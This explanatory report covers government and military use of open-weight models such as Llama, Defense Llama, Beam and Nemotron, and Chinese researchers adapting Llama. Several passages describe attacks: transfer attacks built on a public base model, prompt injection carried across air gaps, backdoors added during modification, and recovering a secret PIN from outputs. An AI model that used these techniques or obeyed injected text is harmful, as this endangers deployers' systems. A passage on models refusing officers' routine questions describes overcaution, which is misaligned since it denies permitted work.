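# Open-weight AI models in government and defense when adversaries hold the same weights

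## What does it mean to run a model whose weights anyone can download?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large language model, which takes in text and produces text, contains billions of weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

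Governments also use open-weight models. Meta has allowed US defense and intelligence agencies to use its Llama models since November 2024. A rival state can download the same files, run them on its own machines and study them for as long as it likes. How much that matters depends on who can access the model a government deploys and how much that model differs from the public one.

### Open and closed weights

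The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send inputs to a service and receive outputs, or use a copy inside an installation that the developer controls. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models work this way. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether their developers publish the weights, the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the code and procedures that produce the weights from the data. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3 come with open weights only, while the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 comes with all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose essential components anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, though people often apply it to any model with open weights. Some open-weight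 licences forbid certain uses, but the files still run for someone who ignores the licence.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, the company could have posted a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which according to the *International AI Safety Report* is a real obstacle for casual users but a minor one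 for a determined user who finds or keeps a copy elsewhere.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also loses the ability to monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse and trace a particular misuse to its source. This can appeal to a defense ministry, because Meta cannot watch what either a foreign laboratory or the Pentagon does with Llama. Nor can anyone cut off a user who has the files and the hardware. Access to closed models is less certain. Zingg and colleagues cite the recent example of the export controls that the US government temporarily placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

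Flaws are just as permanent. Software companies send out fixes through app stores and automatic updates, but open-weight models have no established channel of that kind. A corrected release may also be incompatible with changes a user has made to the model.

Published weights are much harder to interpret than published source code. Programmers write code so that other people can read it, and a reviewer can connect a line of code to what the program does. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a list of several billion numbers. An adversary who downloads a model therefore can't simply read its weaknesses from the weights, but he can run as many experiments on his copy as his hardware allows. The government that uses the model can hardly read the weights any better. It can confirm that nobody has swapped the files by comparing a digital fingerprint of its download with the fingerprint of the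 original, but the comparison doesn't reveal what the developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, put into the model.

### From the public model to the deployed one

Organizations commonly adapt a public model before they use it. One way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data chosen to suit a task. The deployer supplies example inputs with the responses it wants, then adjusts the published weights to make those responses more probable. A military staff might use its own planning documents, and an intelligence agency might use its own reports. The resulting deployed model is derived from the public model but is usually private.

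Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a great deal of memory when the model is large. A cheaper method, now very common, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it under the name low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix and call it W₀. LoRA replaces it with

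W = W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product has the same dimensions as W₀, so the two can be added, but B and A hold far fewer numbers between them. In GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, a single matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million entries. If B is four columns wide and A four rows high, together they have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in each layer of the model, and the part specific to the task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the original. A deployer could then store a hundred specialized versions in about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

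For a government that works this way, nearly all of the deployed model is public and only a small part is its own. A small addition can considerably change what a model does on the task in question, so the proportion does not measure how differently the model behaves. It does show how much of the underlying model an adversary may already have.

There are often other models between the original public model and the deployed one. Zingg and colleagues list several models built for national purposes and derived from American ones, including Bulgaria's BgGPT, which continues the training of Google's Gemma 2, and version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION, which builds on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. A ministry that fine-tuned one of these would be using a model two steps removed from the original. Each party that modifies the model can introduce a fault or a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only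 when a particular trigger is present. Casper and colleagues note that a long series of modifications also makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

### What is secret, and what an attacker can reach

A system built on an open-weight model has four parts, and a deployer can keep some secret while others are public. The first is the public weights, which anyone can download. The second is the fine-tuned weights, which normally stay with the deployer and its contractors. The third is the data and instructions supplied to the model: the documents it can look up and the system prompt, a standing text that the operator places before whatever the user types. The fourth is the network on which the system runs. An agency could run an unmodified Llama on a secret network, where the data and instructions would contain secrets but the model would not. Conversely, a company could fine-tune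 a model on confidential records and offer it to the public through a website.

The Pentagon sorts the cloud services that hold its data by Impact Level. The highest level in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is Level 6, which covers information classified up to SECRET. Providers must keep Level 6 infrastructure separate from the rest of their business. The guide excludes anything above SECRET. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems."

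Descriptions of classified AI also often mention air-gapping, which means cutting a system off from outside networks. The official US definition, which the federal cybersecurity agency reproduces in its glossary (CISA, 2020), requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only manually, under human control. Analysts still bring in foreign news reports, intercepted messages and captured files, and an adversary may have written some of them.

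How dangerous an adversary is depends partly on how much access he has to the deployed model. In the white-box setting, he has that model's weights, so he can calculate how each change to an input would shift the output and search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave. In the black-box setting, he can only send inputs and see the outputs, so he has to improve his attack by trial and error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more strictly, as those in which the attacker also knows the training data.

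A foreign military cannot query a model on a classified American network, but it has full access to the public model from which that model was built. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation. The attacker knows which public model the target is based on and can do anything with his own copy, including fine-tuning it on other data to make surrogate models that imitate the target. He does not know the deployer's data or training settings, and while preparing the attack he cannot send inputs to the target or see its outputs. He must develop inputs on his copy and hope they also work on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Researchers have measured how often these attacks work, and the results vary a good deal.

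Papers use different names for the setting in which the attacker has the public base model but not the private fine-tuned one. Tan and colleagues call it "no-box" with respect to the target. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which deals with models that process both images and text, calls it "grey-box", NIST's label for any partial knowledge. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies the same setting in speech recognition and gives it no special name.

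In the military case, an attacker without access to the target model still needs a way to get his prepared input to it. The most likely route is prompt injection, in which he plants text in material the model will read and the model follows it as an instruction. The manual transfers across an air gap could carry such text in. The assumption that the attacker knows which public model the target descends from is easier to accept for Llama, since Meta announced its approval publicly.

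### What plays the part of the key?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a version of this problem in six rules for army ciphers. The second, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and manuals, and replacing a key after each loss is faster and cheaper than replacing the whole system. Most civilian encryption today follows this rule. The algorithms are public, so outsiders can look for weaknesses, and designers repair or abandon what fails.

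Like a cipher with a public design, an open-weight model is in the enemy's hands from the start, but it is not obvious what would serve as its secret key. A language model is also harder to repair. Zingg and colleagues report that quick fixes, such as a little extra safety training, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better, while retraining from scratch costs too much to do after every discovery. Outside scrutiny is therefore less useful for a language model than for a cipher.

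The fine-tuned weights are the first candidate for a secret that works like a cipher's key. No adversary is going to guess 35 megabytes of numbers. But decrypting a message with the wrong key produces gibberish, while running the public model without the private addition still gives an adversary a close relative of the deployed model. Tan and colleagues use the public model as their stand-in because fine-tuning typically leaves much of the internal processing unchanged. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret protects what the model learned from the private data, but it gives less assurance against an attack on something the public and deployed models share. A deployer who swapped one LoRA addition for another, as one changes a compromised key, would still be building on the same public base.

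A deployer might instead put a secret, such as a password, in the system prompt and order the model not to reveal it. A copy of the weights can then help an adversary infer the secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj and Kaya (2026) placed a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random integers. The PIN slightly shifts the probabilities of the numbers the model generates. An adversary with the same weights can try each candidate PIN in their own copy, calculate how probable it makes the list they have seen, and rank the candidates. From a single list, the method picked the right one of five possibilities (four PINs and no PIN) 77.2 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73 percent after lists containing the PIN or close variants of it were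 removed.

This is much easier than reading an unknown password off a classified system. The adversary had a short list of candidates, the outputs and the model that produced them, whereas a foreign military would normally see no outputs and have only the public model from which the deployed one was built. A system prompt is a poor place for a secret whether the model's weights are open or closed. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), an adversary model trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with rewards for success) extracted full Social Security numbers from test agents running on two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

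That leaves the ordinary keys, which are the network's passwords, encryption keys and access cards. They fit Kerckhoffs's rule well because they are easy to replace and knowing Llama's weights does not help anyone forge them. But they control who may use the system, not how the model responds to its input. If a cleared analyst loads a document containing an adversary's planted instructions, the credentials are all valid, so checking them does not keep those instructions from reaching the model.

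## How did the US government come to use Llama and other open-weight models?

Meta's standard terms for Llama forbid military use. Anyone who downloads the model agrees to the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits using it, or allowing others to use it, for activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. The examples include military uses, warfare, nuclear applications, espionage and anything subject to the State Department's arms export regulations. The policy also prohibits weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. Its wording does not distinguish between countries' armed forces, so the ban applied to the Pentagon as much as to the Chinese military.

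On 4 November 2024 Meta announced what amounted to an exception for the United States. Its president of global affairs wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies that support them. He named 14 of these companies. Six sell cloud services or business software (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake), three are consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services) and three are defense contractors (Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Anduril). The other two, Palantir and Scale AI, build data and AI systems for government customers.

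Most of the uses he described had little to do with combat. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and get planes back into service. Lockheed Martin had added it to AI Factory, its platform for building AI tools, to generate code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on their clouds for sensitive government data, and IBM was bringing it to national security agencies that run their own data centers. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which came much closer to what the policy prohibits.

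Clegg presented the decision as part of the competition with China. He expected a worldwide open standard for AI to emerge, as Linux and Android did in software, and wanted American models to set it. Fortune (2024) counted 13 times that he called Llama "open source" and pointed out that it fails the definition that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the term, had just issued. The Linux Foundation's definition, also new at the time, requires that anyone be able to reuse the model. Llama's licence can't meet that requirement because it excludes armies and makes exceptions for only some of them.

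Clegg's post doesn't mention the ban, but TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* quoted it and called the announcement a significant change. Meta did not add the exception to the licence that the public can read. In August 2026 its website still carried the Llama 3 ban with no exception for the United States, and the 2025 policy for Llama 4 repeats the ban, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a government agency or government partner whose use the policy prohibits can send the company a detailed request for an exception, and Meta decides case by case.

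### What the approval changed

American officers and foreign laboratories had been able to download Llama 3 since April 2024, so Meta's announcement gave no one new access to the files.

The approval mattered to organizations that have to respect a licence. Without it, a contractor that sold the Air Force a product built on Llama would have broken Meta's terms and risked a lawsuit or the loss of its right to use the model. Once Meta approved such uses, the contractor could include Llama in a bid, and cloud companies could openly host it for the military. Neither the ban nor the approval made any difference to people willing to ignore the terms. Meta's FAQ confirms that it cannot monitor downloaded copies, so it is unlikely to notice a breach unless the user makes it public. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) mentions that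 researchers linked to the Chinese military had recently made their own breach public.

Meta's permission is also separate from the government's security approval. A licence exception lets an agency use Llama without breaching Meta's terms, but only the officials responsible for a secret network can decide whether to install it there. A model with both approvals may still have no users. Companies and officials often fail to distinguish permission, approval and use when they announce military AI. Much of what they have announced since 2024 is a plan or a permission, and evidence that personnel use a particular model is harder to find.

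### Defense Llama

One version of Llama already had military users on the day Meta announced its approval of such use. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) introduced a model the company had fine-tuned from Llama 3 for planning military and intelligence operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses. Scale AI offered the model only in controlled government environments, through a platform called Donovan.

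Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that some users from combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field of operations) and other military groups could already use Defense Llama on certain networks. He declined to name the classified networks or the units. DefenseScoop described experimental and operational uses. A spokesperson added that the model was available for integration into command and control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems, but that doesn't show that any customer had integrated it.

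Scale AI built the model because existing ones kept refusing officers' questions. Developers train public models to avoid subjects such as warfare, and the models still avoided those subjects after the military moved them to a classified network. Tadross described an officer who asks for help during an exercise, is told to seek a diplomatic solution and slams the laptop closed. To reduce these refusals, Scale AI fine-tuned Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that reflect the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. To remove the model's informal tone, the company used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people indicate the responses they prefer and training makes similar responses more likely. Scale AI wrote many of its examples from the intelligence agencies' existing style guides for reports.

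In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer on the target's hardness, its distance from civilian facilities, the surroundings and the time available. A second commercial model, which the article does not name, declined the question as out of its scope. It also declined a question about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which Defense Llama answered with several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare and armed groups. Tadross said that answer matched what Iran had done.

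This shows that Defense Llama would answer questions that another model would not, but it is little evidence of the quality of the military advice. It also doesn't show how much Scale AI's training changed Llama, which would require asking the unmodified Llama 3 the same questions. Meta's later policy for Llama 4 adds a ban on removing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta has disabled, so a contractor who wanted to train the refusals out of Llama 4 would apparently need Meta's permission for that as well as for the military use.

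Scale AI had worked on the model over the previous year and described it as a collaboration with Meta and defense experts, so Meta had presumably accepted this military use some time before it told the public. According to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale AI in June 2025 in a $14 billion deal and hired Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The stake gave Meta a financial interest in one of the contractors that benefited from its exception. That September, Scale AI announced a Defense Department deal worth up to $100 million.

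### Allied governments and later uses of Llama

The exception soon covered other countries. Engadget, in *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, cited a Bloomberg report that Meta was giving similar access to governments and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. In September 2025, Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, confirmed in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that this access had been in effect since late 2024. He extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions. He wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government.

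"Access" again meant permission, since a French ministry could already download Llama as easily as a Russian one. Meta's terms for the versions of Llama that process images as well as text also withhold rights from companies and individuals based in the EU. They may use products that firms elsewhere have built on those models, but may not build their own. Kaplan did not say whether the new arrangement lifted this restriction for defense work.

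Kaplan's case for Llama was mostly practical. A government can download the model, fine-tune it on its own secret data and run it at whatever level of classification it needs, without passing that data through an outside AI provider. It can also put the model on devices that soldiers carry in the field. Meta (2025) gave several examples that month of how the US military and its contractors were using Llama:

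- US Special Operations Command had launched SOFChat, its first generative AI platform for the whole command. The startup Legion Intelligence built Llama into it. By Meta's account, special operations forces could now generate intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster, although Meta did not explain how anyone had measured this.
- EdgeRunner AI, another startup, had developed a Llama-based model that runs on ordinary laptops without a connection. It could help service members find a safe place to land an aircraft, translate, or work out how much food and water a unit needs.
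- Lockheed Martin had used Llama to make a virtual expert on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government simulation system, so that software engineers new to it could quickly learn to write compatible code.

Kaplan also mentioned a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command that used AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs.

SOFChat is the strongest evidence here that Llama was in regular use, since a named command had launched it for its own personnel. The Army project was still a trial, and Lockheed Martin's tool helped engineers rather than troops. Open weights are most convenient for uses like EdgeRunner's laptop model, because a soldier without a connection cannot reach a closed model's service. A closed model's developer could install a copy on the laptop, but it would risk letting an enemy capture the weights, its most valuable secret.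 An enemy who captured a laptop with Llama on it would gain only what the contractor and the military had added.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its labels for secret and more highly classified systems. The agreements were with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a young company backed by Nvidia. The Pentagon added Oracle to the list a few hours later, but the list did not include Meta.

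A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still finalizing the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. In June the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new AI directive described the agreements as a step that places advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters." That goes further than the May announcement, when some of the eight companies had been approved but did not yet have finished contracts.

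Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained the agreements on television the same morning. He said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and had therefore signed up several kinds of supplier: infrastructure companies such as Microsoft, developers of proprietary models, and open source, "which is a new effort here at the department."

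The partner he had in mind was evidently Anthropic, whose Claude model was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a set of tools from Palantir. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use any AI it bought for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the designation and the measures against the company were "illegal and baseless."

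Michael's argument supports having several suppliers, and several closed models would meet that need too. Open weights offer a different protection, since the Pentagon's copies would keep working after a dispute with the developer. The developer could still decline to help or stop publishing new versions, and the government's copies would gradually become outdated. What the Pentagon may do with the files also depends on the licence. With Llama, it relies on an exception that Meta granted and could presumably narrow, so it depends legally on Meta even though Meta has no technical means of switching the model off.

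Michael's description of open source as a new effort is a little odd, because Scale AI had reported Llama users on classified networks eighteen months earlier. He may have meant that the department was now dealing directly with developers of open models, whereas it had previously obtained Llama through contractors. He did not say which of the eight companies he counted as open source. Nvidia and Reflection are the most likely, since Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family of models and Reflection set out to build open ones. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, although their best-known products are closed.

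### Reflection's first model

Reflection had not released a model when the Pentagon cleared it for classified networks. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company in March 2024, and according to Laskin it was worth $25 billion by April 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that the company agreed in May to supply its models to the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Reflection presented Beam, its first open model, on 5 October.

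The weights followed on 16 October. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes the model as a "workhorse" for programming and for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. Reflection trained it to finish tasks with less text by penalizing unnecessary output, which makes it cheaper to run. That could be useful on a classified network, where an agency cannot simply rent more computing power from a commercial cloud.

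Reflection now has both an agreement and a model, Beam, but nobody has publicly reported that Beam is in use on a classified network. Its performance is respectable but not exceptional. In the company's own tests, it scored about as well as GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August. Chinese laboratories have strong domestic open models to choose from, so Beam's release probably matters less to China's capabilities than it would if American models were ahead.

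Reflection published Beam's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, unlike Llama's, places no limits on what people use them for. The Pentagon can therefore use Beam without needing an exception that Reflection could later withdraw. The Chinese military could also adapt Beam without breaching Reflection's terms, whereas adapting Llama breached Meta's.

### Palantir's plan for Nemotron

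A partnership that Palantir and Nvidia announced in June 2026 shows how agencies might run open models on isolated networks. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir will customize Nemotron models for the US government and deploy them with Nvidia hardware at air-gapped installations. Agencies can train the models on their own data and will own the results, including the fine-tuned weights. Palantir's existing software will control which data the system may use and keep records for auditors.

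The agencies can then keep training their models on new data and feedback from daily use. Over time, a deployed model could come to differ somewhat from the Nemotron that anyone can download, and two agencies that began with the same version could end up with noticeably different models. An adversary would still know which family of public models to study, because Nvidia and Palantir have announced it, as Meta did with Llama.

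Nvidia wrote about this mainly in the future tense and named no agency that already had a customized Nemotron in production. Much of the work it proposed is civilian. The announcement compares the government, with its roughly three million civilian employees, to a very large company, and mentions food safety and highway infrastructure among the problems AI could help with. It also offers Nemotron for national security, but not every air-gapped installation in the plan is necessarily military.

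### What the president's memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a directive that made the use of open models official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It instructs them to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from large and small suppliers. If a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may customize one or develop their own.

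The memorandum defines eleven terms but not "open-source." Llama would not qualify under the stricter definitions that Fortune described. This hardly matters in practice, because the instruction covers both open-source and commercial technologies, and Llama is commercial.

The memorandum's section on reliability bears more directly on the choice between open and closed models. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial entity or adversary can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement clearly draws on the Anthropic dispute. An agency using a closed model has to get this assurance from the developer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no control over copies on government hardware. The memorandum also directs agencies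 to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

But the requirement covers adversaries as well as vendors. If a foreign laboratory had a transfer attack that reliably made the military's version of Llama give false answers, it would have some capability to degrade the system. Open weights may make it harder to keep an adversary from interfering, even though they make it easier to keep a vendor out.

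The memorandum also orders the government to help protect American AI from foreign theft. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days, until early October, to set up partnerships with willing companies to secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies." These partnerships were to address threats including malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to give it similar abilities. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, take part in simulated attacks and improve data center security.

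This is compatible with the instruction to adapt open models, provided the two apply to different models. The government can protect a closed model's weights from theft while using other models whose weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal its weights or copy it through distillation. Only what the deployer has added is still worth protecting. The memorandum calls for baseline security practices and standard testing methods for national security AI in general, but it has no separate rules for models that an adversary also holds.

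It does encourage agencies to share data and models. Officials were to start joint exchanges so that different parts of the national security establishment could do this across separate networks. Sharing would save agencies from paying repeatedly for the same fine-tuning, but a flaw in one shared model, or in the public model it was built on, could turn up in several agencies at once.

### Closed models reach far more people

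The AI models available to most Pentagon staff do not have open weights. In December 2025 the department introduced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Vincent reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's companies, on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but its dispute with the company ended that plan.

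GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, at Impact Level 5, and officials expect people to use ChatGPT there for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Three million people are eligible to use the portal, though probably far fewer use it regularly. Even so, no open-weight model in the US military is known to reach nearly as many people.

Classified networks do not depend on open-weight models. Claude, a closed model, ran on those networks before the dispute, and several of the companies in the May agreements mainly sell closed models. Agencies use open-weight models when they want to do their own fine-tuning or own the result, or when a device has to work without a connection. On the available evidence, these models are a small but real part of the Pentagon's AI.

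### Is Llama still in use?

The latest public sign of Llama in defense work is a product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, from Scale AI, one of Meta's original partners. In February 2026, Scale AI was still using the page to offer national security customers models built on Llama 3 through Donovan, for planning operations and analyzing targets. An offer to customers is weaker evidence than a unit's description of its own system. Contractors can also replace the model inside a product without telling the public, so SOFChat, for example, may no longer run on the Llama model it used in 2025.

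Meta has moved on to a new family of models, Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-weight model on 15 October under a new licence, the Muse Model License, and did not mention military use. Meta's 2024 and 2025 announcements were about Llama, and it is unclear whether they extend to Muse. The new licence's commercial terms could also affect defense contractors. Marshall notes that a contractor with revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Meta before charging customers for a hosted version.

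An agency that already has Llama can avoid these questions by keeping it. Replacing a model on a classified network also means testing and approving a new one. Llama 3 could therefore remain in some military systems for years after commercial users have stopped using it, and foreign laboratories would have that time to study their own copies.

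## What did Chinese military researchers do with Llama?

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military chatbot on Llama. The report, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, drew mainly on a June 2024 article in a Chinese defense journal. In that article, six researchers described fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight Llama model to answer questions on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT.

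### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from public material such as news reports and websites. The researchers considered existing language models unsuitable because those models invented facts too often. To make a more reliable one, they fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

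Three of the authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, came from separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The journal lists only one grant, from Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian funder.

The team tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that another group had also fine-tuned from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on the BLEU measure and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of another measure, ROUGE. Both measures, usually reported on a scale of 100, count the words and phrases that a model's answer shares with a reference answer, so the scores reflect similar wording more than accuracy. An answer with the wrong range for a missile would lose very little if the rest of the sentence matched. Fine-tuning on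 military dialogues also teaches a model how such answers are usually worded, whether or not it gets the facts right. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the team's conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation think tank in Washington, published his own study, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), on the same day as the Reuters story. It describes two of the team's examples. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for evaluating weapons. The team chose these examples itself, and an analyst could have looked up the laboratory's work on its website.

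### Which Llama was it?

Copies of the Reuters story differ on which Llama model the researchers used. The version of Pomfret and Pang's text on one South African site names Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) refers to "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while the copy in Profit, a Pakistani business publication, refers to "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung also writes that the model came from Llama 2, but the details he gives match the original Llama. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, was still making the mistake of naming Llama 2 in July 2025.

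The model was almost certainly the original LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B as their base model in the article's abstract. The February date fits only the original, because Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Haver (2025) also identifies the model as Llama 13B in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future.

The version matters because Meta had not released the original LLaMA to the general public. Meta granted access case by case to researchers for noncommercial work, according to company terms quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The weights soon leaked. According to *Llama (language model)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Meta sent takedown requests in March 2023, and the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub complied. It is not publicly known how the ChatBIT team obtained its copy. One of the university researchers could have applied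 to Meta, or the team could have downloaded the leaked files.

The best-known case of a foreign military adapting an "open" American model, ChatBIT, thus involved a model that Meta had tried to restrict. Its weights also differed from those of the American military's Defense Llama, which Scale AI built on Llama 3, a model Meta trained separately. ChatBIT showed that researchers working with the PLA were able and willing to adapt a Llama model. They could have downloaded Llama 3 just as easily, but nothing in their article suggests that they had studied the version American forces were about to use.

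### Where the 90 percent came from

Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were "roughly 90%" as capable as GPT-4, but that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The 90% figure appears to come from publicity for Vicuna, the model that ChatBIT beat. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) said the model had reached more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. GPT-4 was the judge, and a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific."

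Cheung correctly links the figure to Vicuna but still gives it as a share of GPT-4's performance. The ChatBIT abstract reports no comparison with GPT-4. Vicuna was also a modest baseline, since it cost about $300 to train.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, was skeptical for another reason. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese team was fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens. For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is an ordinary amount; Vicuna's makers used about 70,000 conversations. But Pineau had reason to doubt that so little data could improve the model's general ability much.

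Nobody has shown that a military unit used ChatBIT. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or whether it had entered service. Haver discussed the project again in June 2025 and described it only as a study.

### Jamming, war games and policing

ChatBIT was one of several projects. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, on training aircraft to jam enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and smaller AI agents, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted the tactics as the opponent maneuvered. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent.

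This result is more specific than ChatBIT's and more directly about combat. However, the researchers designed both the simulation and its scoring, and a real radar operator would adapt in ways a simulated one might not.

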